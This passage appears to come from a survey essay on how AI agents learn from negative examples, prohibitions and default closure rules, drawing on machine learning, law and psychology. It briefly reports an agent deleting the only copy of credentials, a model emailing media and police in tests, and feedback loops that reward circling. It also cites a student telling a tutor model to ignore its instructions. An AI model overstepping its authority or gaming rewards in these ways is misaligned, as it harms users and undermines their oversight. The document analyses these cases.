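| New files | 16 | 0.10 |
| Files without a backup | 16 | 0.10 |
| Files that are new or without a backup | 24 | 0.03 |

The last row is the correct rule, the prohibition that matches "old and backed up". Three refusals of obviously unsuitable files have made it the least likely of the four. A user who expects this reasoning should include some files that are only just off-limits.

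### Changing one thing at a time

A minimal pair consists of a positive and a negative example that differ in only one feature. Such a pair shows a learner that eliminates rules which feature mattered, if the learner records that feature. Winston's program relied on its teacher to supply these pairs, and without them it had to guess which difference was important. Programs that learn statistical patterns from thousands of examples are a harder test for minimal pairs, because they don't eliminate rules one at a time.

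In 2020 Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton paid people to edit film reviews so that positive ones became negative and vice versa, changing as little else as possible. With ordinary reviews, a program often can't tell which words make a review positive or negative. If people who review horror films tend to dislike them, it may learn that the word "horror" signals a negative review. But an original review and its edited version are about the same horror film, so the word can't explain why one is positive and the other negative.

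A simple word-based classifier trained on about 1,700 ordinary reviews got 80% of new ordinary reviews right but only 51% of edited ones, which is no better than chance. Adding the edited versions to its training data raised its accuracy on edited reviews to 87%. Adding the same number of ordinary reviews raised it only to 54%, so the improvement came from the pairing and not just from having more data. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, got 82% of edited reviews right without seeing any in training.

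But the edited test reviews came from the same process as the edited training reviews, so some of the gain may come from the models' familiarity with that style of editing. Later in 2020, William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman tested edited data on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained with the edits generalised no better to other datasets than models trained on the same amount of unedited data.

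In 2022, Nitish Joshi and He He found a likely reason. There are usually several ways to reverse a label, but each editor uses only one or a few. A model trained on the pairs learns to rely on the features that editors changed and may make too little use of others that matter just as much. For example, a model trained on many edits involving "not" may get better at handling negation but worse at detecting a change from "some" to "all". They also found that edits could strengthen misleading patterns already in the data.

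Something similar could happen in the file example if the user gives a hundred minimal pairs, all of old files, and the files in each pair differ only in whether they have a backup. Candidate elimination would leave age undecided. A statistical learner would give age no weight, because backups predict every verdict perfectly, and it would let the agent delete new files as long as they had backups. The hundred pairs contain less information about the rule than two pairs that change different features, which is why the smallest teaching set has a separate near miss for each requirement.

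### Naming the fault and giving the reason

A user can also say what was wrong. If the user refuses a file and adds "because it has no backup", the agent can eliminate every rule that doesn't require a backup. This removes 16 of the 32 rules left after the first permission, however many other differences there are, so a far miss becomes as informative as a near miss. In Haussler's example, naming one fault in each of the ten refusals would reduce the 1,024 broadest rules to one.

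In 2018 Sanjoy Dasgupta and colleagues studied a learner that justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier example. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher names a feature that distinguishes the new case from the earlier one. They proved that, for several kinds of concept, the number of mistakes depends on the size of the concept, not on the total number of features. The learner doesn't have to search through the irrelevant differences because the teacher names a relevant one.

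For trajectories, the equivalent is to name the step that went wrong. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by having people mark the steps in a language model's solutions to maths problems, stopping at the first mistake. They then trained two models to pick the best of many solutions, one on these labels and the other only on whether the final answer was correct. The first picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems and the second for 72.4%. The two had different training data, but labelling steps also did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference. In maths, people can usually agree on which step is wrong, but a forty-step clean-up may go wrong because of a combination of steps that would each have been fine alone.

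A negative example can have faults that the user doesn't name. A user who won't let an agent delete a new file "because it has no backup" may not have considered the file's age, so the agent shouldn't conclude that deleting new files is fine. The stated reason also covers only missing backups. "Because I'd lose the only copy" would cover corrupt backups too, and it wouldn't apply to a file that has a duplicate elsewhere.

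To use a reason like this, the agent needs to know how the world works. In 1986 Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli described a program that learned when it is safe to stack one object on another from a single example, a box on an end table. It already had the rules that an object can support anything lighter than itself and that weight is volume times density. It used these to explain why the box could safely go on the table, and it ignored the colours of the two objects because they played no part in the explanation.

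One example was enough because the program's background knowledge supplied most of what it needed, so the lesson could only be as good as that knowledge. An agent that understands why the user wants to keep the only copy of a file will still delete it if it mistakes a synchronised folder for a backup. Deleting a file from a synchronised folder on one device deletes it from all of them.

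## What a prohibition implies about everything not mentioned

An agent can know exactly why a user forbade three actions and still not know whether it may take a fourth. Suppose the user says, "Don't delete the backups, change any passwords or touch the payroll folder." The disk is nearly full, and the agent considers moving the user's photo library to an external drive. The instruction doesn't cover this, so the agent needs a closure rule, a default for cases nobody has mentioned. The two options are "permitted unless forbidden" and "forbidden unless permitted".

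The three prohibitions are consistent with two readings. If everything the user didn't mention is allowed, the agent may move the photos. If everything the user didn't mention is forbidden, the agent may not move them, but it also may not open a text file, since the user never mentioned that either.

### Would the user have mentioned it?

The argument for "permitted unless forbidden" depends on the speaker being helpful. The user wants the agent to avoid certain actions, knows what they are, and can add one more to the list with almost no effort. If the user objected to moving the photos, they would have said so. They didn't, so the agent may move them.

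The inference that anything not prohibited is allowed rests on the weak premise that the user knows what to list. An agent with access to a computer can do so many things that the user never thinks of most of them. People also leave out rules that seem too obvious to state, such as that a house-sitter must not sell the furniture.

This reply removes a reason for thinking the fourth action is permitted, but it doesn't show that the action is forbidden. The argument for "forbidden unless permitted" also needs the premise that a harmful action is usually worse than a needless delay. Given that premise, an agent that can't tell harmful unmentioned actions from harmless ones should avoid them all. But users leave most steps of most tasks unmentioned, so an agent that followed this default literally would get very little done.

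How much an omission shows depends on how thorough the user is. Let p be the chance that the user objects to an action, and q the chance that they would mention an objection if they had one. If the user leaves the action off the list, the odds that they object are p(1 − q) to 1 − p. The table assumes that p is one half.

| Chance that the user would have mentioned an objection | Chance that the user objects to an unmentioned action |
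|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

Suppose again that a wrong action does 100 units of harm and needless restraint does 1. The agent should then act only if the chance of an objection is below about 1%, so the user would have to mention more than 99% of their objections, which few people do. But a user is very unlikely to object to opening a text file, and little is at stake, so the agent can go ahead even if the user tends to leave objections unmentioned. A single default for every action ignores these differences in how likely an objection is and how much harm a mistake would do.

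### Lists in law and computer security

Courts face the same problem when they interpret lists. Under the canon *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, expressing one thing excludes others. If a park sign bans cars and motorcycles, bicycles are presumably allowed, because whoever wrote the sign would have thought of them and listed them if they were banned. But few people would conclude that lorries are allowed, even though the sign doesn't mention them either.

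In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the US Supreme Court limited the *expressio unius* canon, which treats the mention of some things as excluding others. The canon applies only when the listed items form an associated group or series, so that leaving something out looks like a choice and not an oversight. An English judge had called the canon "a valuable servant, but a dangerous master" in 1888.

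Drafters can avoid the problem by writing down the closure rule. The Tenth Amendment to the US Constitution reserves to the states or the people any power that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government, so the default for that government is "forbidden unless permitted". The Ninth Amendment bars readers from concluding that individuals have only the rights the Constitution lists.

In computer security, a deny-list blocks the items on it and lets everything else through, while an allow-list lets through only the items on it. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended basing access on permission because mistakes are then easier to notice. Someone an administrator forgets to put on an allow-list can't get in and complains, but someone left off a deny-list by mistake gets in, and perhaps nobody notices.

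An allow-list can still permit too much if its entries are broad. Blocking `rm`, the usual Linux command for deleting files, doesn't block `find`, which searches for files but can also delete them. A user who instead allows only a few harmless-looking commands might well include `find`, and the agent could still use it to delete files.

### What people infer from a list of rules

People don't seem to apply the same closure rule in every situation. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, taught people sets of rules, then asked about acts the rules didn't cover. In the first study, with 114 participants, people who had learned prohibitions tended to judge the unmentioned acts permitted, while the judgments of people who had learned permissions didn't differ from chance. Another study, with 49 participants, found the same pattern.

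In a later study with 93 people, the two groups differed sharply, and those taught permissions tended to treat unmentioned acts as forbidden. A third group learned a mixture of permissions and prohibitions and answered more like the prohibition group. So adding a few permissions to a list of prohibitions may not be enough to make people treat everything else as forbidden.

Some participants explained their answers with the helpful-speaker argument. One, asked about squeaky mice and a green barn, wrote that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that". The inference is sensible in a tiny invented world, where someone could easily have written a rule for every barn. It is much less safe to infer from a hurried instruction about a whole computer that anything it doesn't prohibit is allowed.

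Gaus and Nichols also defend "permitted unless forbidden" as a principle for societies, because circumstances change constantly and people can explore new ones more effectively if they don't have to justify every act. I think this argument supports giving an agent some freedom, but mainly where its mistakes are small and someone can correct them.

### How a distant prohibition can widen permission

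A far miss eliminates very few rules, so a learner that only eliminates rules should hardly react to one, but people can react quite strongly. In the first experiment in *How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015), 175 psychology students judged how far a property extended. For example, they might learn that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain, then estimate the chance that Nirvana's music does too.

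With one positive example, the students' average estimate for items like Nirvana was 35%. When they also learned that something quite different, such as the sound of a falling rock, lacked the property, the average rose to 54%, so the negative example had made them more willing to generalise.

The students also wrote down a rule to explain what they had learned. The negative example shifted their rules towards the broadest category that still excluded it, which was all music. Students whose rules were that broad gave items like Nirvana an average of 73%, while those with narrower rules gave 27% or less. A second experiment with 79 students used only animals and found a smaller effect of the same kind. Students were more willing to extend a property of dogs to donkeys after learning that magpies lacked it.

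Voorspoels and colleagues attribute this to people's assumptions about the speaker. A speaker who meant that only classical music elicits alpha waves would have chosen a closer negative example, such as Metallica. Choosing a falling rock suggests that the property extends further. In simulations where the speaker picked the negative example at random from everything without the property, generalisation to Nirvana increased only slightly. In simulations with a helpful speaker, the increase was closer to the one seen in people.

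The third experiment tested the explanation on 200 people recruited online. Some heard that people in an earlier study had judged the negative example helpful. Others picked one of 49 face-down cards and believed they had drawn the fact at random, although every card led to the same fact. The negative example made the first group generalise 0.41 standard deviations more broadly but had no detectable effect on the second. The two groups also saw different practice and filler questions, chosen to make each story believable, so the effect may not come from the story alone.

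*Negative evidence and inductive generalisation* (2007) had already reported that adding a negative example to a positive one supported generalisation in preschoolers, older children and adults. In *Raising argument strength using negative evidence*, Heussen, Voorspoels and colleagues then asked 32 students which of two arguments gave better reason to believe that Bach's music elicits alpha waves. The only premise of the first was that Shostakovich's music does, and the second had the further premise that AC/DC's does not. For arguments like these, students preferred the one with the negative example nearly half the time, but less than 20% of the time when the negative example came from the same group as the other two, as Haydn would.

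A result of nearly half could mean that students were guessing, so in a further experiment 14 students judged each conclusion before and after learning of the exception. Their confidence rose in 34% of cases when the exception came from a contrasting group, compared with 6% when it came from the same group. Heussen and colleagues did not claim to know why. In the later study by Voorspoels and colleagues, adding Metallica did not make people surer about Bach, possibly because they were already fairly sure.

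An agent that reasons like these students could take a warning as permission to do anything the warning doesn't mention. Suppose the user lets it delete an old log and adds, "Just don't delete the operating system." If the user chose that example to mark the boundary, the agent is allowed to delete almost anything else. But the user might have mentioned the operating system only because losing it would be a disaster, in which case the agent can't tell from the warning whether it is allowed to delete the files in between.

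### Feedback as a message

Users also react to what an agent has already done, and the agent has to interpret those reactions. It could treat praise and scolding as positive and negative amounts and try to maximise the total, or it could treat them as messages about which actions are correct. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested which kind of learner people's feedback suits.

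Participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Each of 24 dogs took a single step, and the participant responded on a scale that ran from a mild shock to a few treats, with doing nothing in between. Of 39 people, 36 gave feedback that would have let a dog gain more reward than punishment by going in circles. A dog that is praised for each step towards the house, and punished little or not at all for walking back, collects the most reward by repeating those steps and never reaching the house.

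One such loop ran along the path, through the garden and back to the start. With each response scored from −1 to +1, a lap earned an average of 1.2 points, including the scolding in the garden. A learner that maximises its score would therefore accept the scolding to earn the praise. Participants could have foreseen this, since 25 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to no feedback.

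The responses fell into two main patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 responded mostly to where the dog ended up, rewarding it for being on the path even if it was walking the wrong way. An agent that knows praise is a message can still misread it, because praise for an allowed action can look the same as praise for the right one.

In further experiments, people trained programs that learned as they went. They easily taught the programs that treated feedback as messages, but often struggled to teach those that maximised it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the message.

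### What a trainer's silence means

A trainer who says nothing may be satisfied, or may be withholding praise. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) models both possibilities. In the model, the trainer first judges whether an action was correct, with some chance of error, then decides whether to respond. Trainers differ in how often they stay silent after actions they think are correct and after actions they think are wrong.

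The table shows how Loftin and colleagues classified 227 training sessions in their user studies. The last column is based on the assumptions that half of all actions are correct and that trainers misjudge 5% of actions, stay silent 90% of the time where their strategy calls for silence, and stay silent 10% of the time elsewhere.

| Trainer's usual response | Sessions | Chance that an action was correct if the trainer stayed silent |
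|---|---|---|
| Rewards correct actions, ignores mistakes | 125 | 0.14 |
| Rewards correct actions, punishes mistakes | 93 | 0.50 |
| Ignores correct actions, punishes mistakes | 6 | 0.86 |
| Rarely responds | 3 | 0.50 |

An agent that takes silence as approval would badly misread the largest group of trainers. If a trainer in that group ignored the same mistake twice, the agent would be 97% sure that the action was correct. An agent that takes silence as disapproval would abandon correct actions when a trainer in the third group saw no need to comment. Loftin and colleagues built one learning program that is given the trainer's strategy and another that works it out during training. Both could learn from less feedback than programs that treated feedback as a number.

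A user who gives only prohibitions resembles the trainers in the third group, but those trainers watched each action before staying silent. A user who writes a list in advance hasn't seen the actions left off it and may never have imagined them, so leaving them off doesn't imply approval. Likewise, when an agent works overnight, the user's silence the next morning isn't approval if they haven't read the log.

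### "Don't email the client or the board"

Suppose an agent is helping with a product launch that is running late. The user tells it, "Don't email the client or the board." A journalist has written to ask about the launch, and the agent considers replying.

Under "permitted unless forbidden", it may reply. "Forbidden unless permitted" prevents the reply, but also stops it from emailing the engineer on the project team whose revised dates it needs. Almost any user would want it to email the engineer but not send the reply.

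Treating the client and the board as examples of what is forbidden also leaves it unclear whether the agent may email the journalist. They could be examples of "everyone outside the project team", which includes the journalist, or of "people the project answers to", which doesn't. A learner that assumed the user had picked them at random from all the forbidden recipients would favour the narrower category. That assumption is probably wrong, because the user probably named the two recipients the agent was most likely to email.

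The agent should ask whether the user would have thought of each recipient. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the user would object to emailing the journalist, but only a 10% chance that they would have thought to say so. Leaving the journalist off the list then lowers the chance of an objection only to 94%. For the engineer, suppose there is a 10% chance that the user would object, and a 50% chance that they would have mentioned it if they did. The omission lowers the chance of an objection to 5%, and emailing the engineer by mistake would do little harm. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would lead to the same conclusion.

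The agent may not know why the user gave the instruction, but none of the likely reasons supports replying. If the delay is confidential, telling a journalist is worse than telling the client. If the user wants to break the news in person, an article would spoil that too. If the board has merely complained about too many emails, that reason doesn't apply to the journalist, but it doesn't authorise a statement to the press either.

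A reasonable compromise is to allow ordinary steps of the task unless they are forbidden, and to require permission for everything else. The agent could then email the engineer but would have to ask about the journalist. However, it can be hard to tell which steps are ordinary. In Qu and colleagues' test, Claude Code deleted the only copy of some credentials while tidying a directory, a task that ordinarily involves deleting files.

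Language-model agents sometimes go much further than their instructions. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 frequently took drastic steps, including emailing the media and law enforcement, in tests where it found serious wrongdoing by its users, had command-line access and had been told something like "take initiative". Those prompts encouraged boldness, so the tests show little about how an agent behaves under a plain list of prohibitions.

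Qu and colleagues' comparison of prompts is more relevant to unmentioned actions, because Claude Code overstepped more often when the prompt didn't say what the user had authorised. In the email example, the user could state the closure rule as well as the two prohibitions: "Email the project team as needed, but ask me before you contact anyone else."

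## Showing robots and software agents what not to do

The user in the email example could put the closure rule into words, but sometimes it is easier to show an agent a mistake than to describe it. Agents make plenty of mistakes that can serve as negative examples. However, a program that only sorts cases needs just a boundary. An agent must also choose an action, and a negative example doesn't show which one to take.

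### One wrong action out of twenty

A spam filter either blocks an email or lets it through, so feedback that blocking was wrong also identifies the right action. If an agent has 20 possible actions, and exactly one is right but all are equally likely to be it, feedback that identifies the right action provides 4.3 bits of information, while feedback that rules out one wrong action provides 0.07 bits.

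The gap is wider for longer tasks. A task with ten steps and four options at each has 4¹⁰ possible plans, or about a million. If only one plan works, a successful run identifies it, but a failed run rules out only the plan that was tried. If someone also tells the agent that the third action was wrong, it can rule out every plan with that action in third place, which is a quarter of them.

Real tasks usually have several acceptable solutions, and agents usually start with some preferences among them. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants it to delete an old settings file, a 30% chance that it should ask first, and a 10% chance that it should archive the file. If the user forbids the deletion, the chance that it should ask rises to 75%. A negative example is therefore much more useful to an agent that already knows the sensible alternatives. Researchers mostly combine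 negative examples with successful ones, which supply those alternatives.

Failed behaviour is also different from forbidden behaviour. A robot that drops a cup has failed at something it was allowed to try, while an agent that frees up disk space by deleting a colleague's files may have succeeded at its task. Most experiments use failures, because a simulator or a software test can detect them automatically. These experiments show how well agents learn from contrasts, but not whether an agent will respect a limit that makes its task harder.

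### Robots that learn from failed attempts

In *Donut as I Do* (2011), Daniel Grollman and Aude Billard taught a robot arm to stand a foam block on its end and to launch a ball into a basket by showing it only people's failed attempts. A robot that learns from demonstrations usually imitates their average. Grollman and Billard instead used a probability distribution with a dip in the middle, like a donut, so the robot favoured movements near the failed ones but not the failed average itself. The robot copied the demonstrators where they had all moved in much the same way and explored more widely where their movements differed.

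This method treats every failure as if it were close to a success. The demonstrations narrow the search, and the robot finds the right movement by trial and error. If the demonstrators had misunderstood the task, searching near their attempts would have wasted time.

Kyriacos Shiarlis, João Messias and Shimon Whiteson used successes as well in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016). Inverse reinforcement learning works out what reward a demonstrator seems to be pursuing. Their method describes each run by its features, such as the number of steps a robot spends close to a person. The robot's policy, its way of choosing actions, must match the average feature counts of the successful demonstrations. Among the policies that do, the method looks for one that maximises

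H(π) + Σₖ θₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σₖ θₖ²

The first term, H(π), measures how random the policy's choices are, and favouring randomness stops the robot from learning behaviour that the demonstrations don't support. For each feature k, zₖ is the policy's average count minus the average count in the failed runs. The best value of θₖ is zₖ/λ, and the method adds this to the feature's weight in the reward.

Suppose the failed runs spent an average of six steps close to a person, and the robot's current policy spends two. If λ is 4, the added weight is (2 − 6)/4 = −1, so the robot learns to keep away from people. If the failed runs and the current policy both spend ten steps in the corridor, the corridor gets no extra weight. A smaller λ increases the influence of the failures.

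Far misses cause trouble here too. If the failed runs also happened to go through the left-hand door, the robot will learn to avoid that door. The successful demonstrations limit this problem if they also used the door, because the robot has to match them.

Shiarlis and colleagues tested their method on simulated and real-robot data. It learned faster and generalised better than a standard method that used only successes, especially when there were few successes. This is evidence that failures can help, but the researchers did not restrict the failures to near misses.

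Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nearness directly in *WorldGuide*. They trained robots that act on camera images and written instructions. In one typical failure, the gripper closes slightly to one side of an object and lifts nothing. The movement looks so much like a successful grasp that a model trained mostly on successes may predict that the object will rise.

Their method first trains a world model, a program that predicts what will follow from an action, on both successful and failed runs. It then pairs each stretch of a successful run with a failed run of the same task. Among failures that begin at about the same point in the task, it chooses the one that looks most like the success. Further training pushes the model's predictions for the two apart, which sharpens the boundary between success and failure. Finally, the robot learns to imitate expert actions while avoiding actions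 whose predicted outcomes are far from the successful one.

The table shows success rates on 12 simulated two-armed tasks, in standard scenes and in scenes with randomised objects, lighting and backgrounds.

| What the world model learned from | Standard scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Successes only | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Successes and failures, unpaired | 83.0% | 83.5% |
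| Each success paired with a random failure of the same task | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| Paired with a failure at the same point in the task | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| Paired with the most similar of those failures | 85.7% | 86.1% |

Pairing successes with random failures worked worse than not pairing them, and worse than having no world model. Liu and colleagues explain that random pairs differ in scene layout and task stage, so the model learns to distinguish scenes and stages instead of success and failure. Most of the improvement came from matching the task stage. Choosing the most similar failure added only one or two points, which could be partly luck. Even the most similar failure may differ from the success in several ways, so these pairs only approximate near misses.

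The robots also did worse when the failures had too much influence. Doubling the weight on the world model's evaluations, relative to imitating the experts, lowered the success rate by 3.3 points, because staying away from the boundary kept the robots from completing some tasks. In a real-robot test too small to show much, the method succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts, compared with 7 of 60 for each of two other models.

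### Wrong answers in a prompt

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without retraining. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, tested this with GPT-3.5-Turbo on seven sets of reasoning problems. One prompt contained a correct solution and a wrong one, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes in the wrong one. On six of the seven sets, the model did worse with this prompt than with no examples.

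A fairer comparison is with a prompt that contained two correct solutions. Replacing one of them with a wrong solution made no difference on three sets and lowered accuracy on four.

The recommended method keeps wrong solutions out of the prompt. It finds a problem similar to the new one that the model previously got wrong, then shows the model a correct solution to a problem like the one it missed. The better of two versions of the method did better than showing two randomly chosen correct solutions on every set, but by less than 2.5 points on six of them. This is fairly weak evidence that a model's errors help in choosing examples.

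The unsuccessful prompt showed right and wrong solutions to different problems, so the model had to find the mistake among many irrelevant differences. In *No Need for Explanations* (2025), Lisa Alazraki and colleagues instead showed models a wrong and a correct answer to the same maths question. The models did better with these pairs than with ordinary worked examples. Adding an explanation of each mistake made them do worse, apparently because they followed the explanations too closely.

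An explanation has less to add when the correct answer is next to the wrong one, because a capable model can often find the fault by itself. A user's refusal of a file comes with no correct version to compare it with, so this need not conflict with the earlier finding that naming a fault makes a negative example much more informative.

Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, choose negative examples from a model's own mistakes. They have the model answer questions about a large set of labelled images and save every image it gets wrong, along with its wrong answer. For each new question, the model makes a preliminary guess. The method then finds saved images for which the model wrongly gave a similar answer and adds them to the prompt as "tricky examples". If the model guesses "brick", the prompt might include an image of a concrete building that the model once mistook for brick.

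These images are near misses in Porter's sense because they are close to what the learner currently believes. The prompt gives only their correct labels and omits the model's earlier mistakes, but a photograph labelled "concrete" still works as a negative example of brick.

An ablation, which adds or removes one part of a method to measure its effect, shows that the choice of mistakes matters. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

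| Examples in the prompt | Bird species | General questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Similar images | 81.2% | 43.2% |
| Similar images and random past mistakes | 81.2% | 42.9% |
| Similar images and matching past mistakes | 82.6% | 47.8% |

Random mistakes did not help, whereas matching ones added 4.6 points on the general questions. The gain for birds was small, probably because similar images had already provided most of the benefit. Zhao and Yu acknowledge that the method depends on an informative first guess. If the guess is unrelated to the right answer, the method will look up the wrong mistakes.

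Closely matched examples can also mislead a model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. Models given these reviews in the prompt instead of ordinary ones were less accurate on new reviews, and sometimes less accurate than with no examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models took the reversal as part of the rule. The edited reviews replaced the originals rather than appearing beside them, so the study didn't test minimal pairs. But the result resembles Joshi and He's finding that a model may learn the edit itself when every edit in its training data is of the same kind.

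### Lessons from failed runs

A failed run may be thousands of words long, so storing a short lesson from it is often more practical than storing the whole run. *ReasoningBank* (2025), by Siru Ouyang and colleagues, describes an agent that does this. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes a few lessons, which may be strategies to reuse or pitfalls to avoid. The agent looks up relevant lessons before similar tasks.

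The agent completed 46.5% of 187 tasks on a simulated shopping website with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well, a difference of only six tasks. Adding failures to an older system, which stores routines for the agent to follow, lowered its success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%. That system gives the agent routines to copy even when they come from failed runs, whereas a lesson can describe what to do instead.

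The failures were whichever runs went wrong, so most were probably not near misses. Ouyang and colleagues also had the agent attempt the same task several times and compare the results, which makes the successes and failures more alike.

*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) stores the difference between good and bad behaviour as numbers instead of words. The method records a model's internal activity during successful and failed runs of the same task. If the model has never succeeded, the method compares useful steps within a failed run with faulty ones, such as commands that caused an error or repeated the previous command. The difference in activity gives a direction from bad behaviour towards good. On a similar task, the method pushes the model's internal activity in that direction at every step.

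The table shows average scores on four simulated environments for the model Qwen3-8B.

| Memory | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.6 |
| Written workflows | 37.9 |
| Stored direction | 36.3 |
| Both | 41.9 |

The written workflows did slightly better than the stored direction, perhaps because they name the actions to take. Combining the two gave the highest score, as it did with two smaller models. The method needs negative examples to calculate a difference, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed compared with the successes.

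Lessons can also help while an agent is being trained. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model compare two of a coding agent's attempts at the same repair and write advice for the agent. They trained agents with different kinds of advice, then tested the agents without any. Agents trained without advice solved 35.3% of the test problems on average.

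Near-answer hints, which included concrete code changes, reduced this to 32.7%, and a bank of general advice reduced it to 34.1%. Advice that explained when and why a repair strategy works, but left the agent to find and write the code, raised it to 38.3%. The experiment compares kinds of advice, so it doesn't isolate the effect of failures.

The training method also needs failures. The agent attempts each task several times and learns from differences in the results, so it learns nothing when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With the explanatory advice, 46.5% of the groups of attempts contained both successes and failures, compared with 39.0% with near-answer hints, partly because the hints more often led the agent to succeed on every attempt.

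### Training on failed runs and wrong actions

An agent can also train on failures directly. In *Learning From Failure* (2024), Renxi Wang and colleagues trained language models on both successful and failed runs. They added a note to each prompt to specify which kind of run to produce, and always requested a successful one after training. The models learned to tell good runs from bad ones by learning to produce both, and they performed better than models trained on successes alone or on a mix without the notes.

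In *Trial and Error* (2024), Yifan Song and colleagues trained an agent on expert runs, then let it attempt the same tasks. They paired each failed attempt with the expert's run and trained the agent to prefer the expert's. On new tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 53.0 to 65.0. Such preference training can also affect behaviour that nobody objected to.

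The agent with the lower score had trained only on expert runs, so the improvement came from the failures or from the extra training that used them. The pairs were mostly far misses, because once an agent takes a wrong turn, the rest of its run may have little in common with the expert's.

*CWM* (Banerjee, 2026) narrowed the comparison to single actions, again in ScienceWorld. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to score a valid action higher than 16 wrong ones in the same situation. Some of the wrong actions had no effect, the simulation rejected others, and the rest belonged to a different task. A second model trained on the same data but evaluated each action separately.

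The hardest test used 74 cases in which changing one word made a valid action wrong, such as "cool the water" instead of "heat the water". The model that had learned by comparison ranked the valid action first in 69 cases, and the other trained model did so in 64. An untrained model ranked it first in 36, fewer than random guessing would. The two trained models did equally well when the wrong actions were ones the simulation rejects.

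The results suggest that comparing actions helps a model recognise near misses, although a difference of five cases is small. They don't show whether training on near misses helps, because Banerjee used the one-word changes only for testing.

In a second test from the same study, a version of the model ranked all the valid actions at each step of a task. It put the expert's next action first in only 14.5% of 534 steps, and among the top ten in 60.2%. The model had learned which actions are possible, but choosing between them requires a plan for the whole task. Banerjee has not yet tested the model as part of a complete agent.

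### Paired responses in written rules

Developers also put negative examples in written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has included pairs of acceptable and unacceptable responses since its first version in May 2024. In one example, a developer sets up the model as a maths tutor that gives hints but not full answers. A student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. In the acceptable response, the model works through the problem with the student, and in the unacceptable one, it gives the solution.

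Pairs like this give the model an action as well as a boundary. They keep the situation the same and change the response, whereas near misses in the file example keep the response the same and change the situation. An agent may need both kinds. Suppose the user writes these examples for it:

| Situation | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| An old report with no backup | Leave it and ask the user | Delete it |
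| The same report with a backup | Delete it | Leave it and ask the user |

Each row shows the agent what to do in one case, and comparing the rows shows that the right action depends on the backup. From the first row alone, the agent could learn how to handle that report but not when it may delete one.

AI companies' prompting guides tend to favour the positive half of such pairs. OpenAI has advised developers to say what a model should do instead of only what it shouldn't. In its example, a customer-service prompt that only forbids asking for passwords becomes one that sends the customer to a help page instead. Anthropic has given similar advice, and Google has recommended showing its Gemini models patterns to follow rather than patterns to avoid. This makes sense for an agent that has to act, but the guides give no experimental results to support it. No published test appears to measure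 how much the unacceptable responses in the Model Spec contribute, either.

| Source | Negative examples | Compared with | Near misses? | Does an ablation isolate their effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grollman and Billard | Failed movements | Other failed movements | Assumed to be | No |
| Shiarlis and colleagues | Failed demonstrations | Successful demonstrations | Not necessarily | Yes, for adding failures |
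| Liu and colleagues | Failed robot runs | Successful runs at the same stage of the task | Approximately | Yes, for both failures and nearness |
| Liang, Ying and colleagues | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions to other problems | No | Yes, and showing them didn't help |
| Alazraki and colleagues | Wrong answers | Correct answers to the same questions | Some | Partly |
| Zhao and Yu | Images the model once got wrong | Similar images with correct labels | Yes, relative to the model's guess | Yes |
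| Ouyang and colleagues | Lessons from failed runs | Lessons from successful runs | Mostly not | Yes, but the difference is six tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Failed runs and faulty steps | Successful runs and useful steps | Some | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Lessons from pairs of attempts | Other kinds of advice | Not by design | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Failed runs labelled as such | Successful runs | No | Yes |
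| Song and colleagues | Failed runs | Expert runs of the same task | Mostly not | Partly, because training also lasted longer |
| Banerjee | Wrong actions | A valid action in the same situation | Only in one test | No, only the effect of the training method |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Unacceptable responses | Acceptable responses to the same request | Often | None published |

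## When a forbidden example makes the behaviour more likely

Showing a forbidden action to a program that eliminates rules does no harm, but showing it to a language model can make the action more likely. A language model writes by estimating which word or part of a word should come next, and the text it has just read affects those estimates. Priming is a rise in the chance of a behaviour caused by mentioning or showing it, even as something to avoid.

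In the experiments so far, models usually avoided an item when an instruction named it as forbidden. But leaving an agent's failed action in the text it reads before its next attempt, or training a model on bad examples that carry a warning, often made the unwanted behaviour more likely, at least in small models.

### Naming the forbidden word

Older language models often ignored the word "not". In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), Truong, Baldwin and colleagues asked models to complete sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of". The models gave far more wrong answers when the prompt began with "An expectorant is a type of medicine", because they tended to repeat what they had just read.

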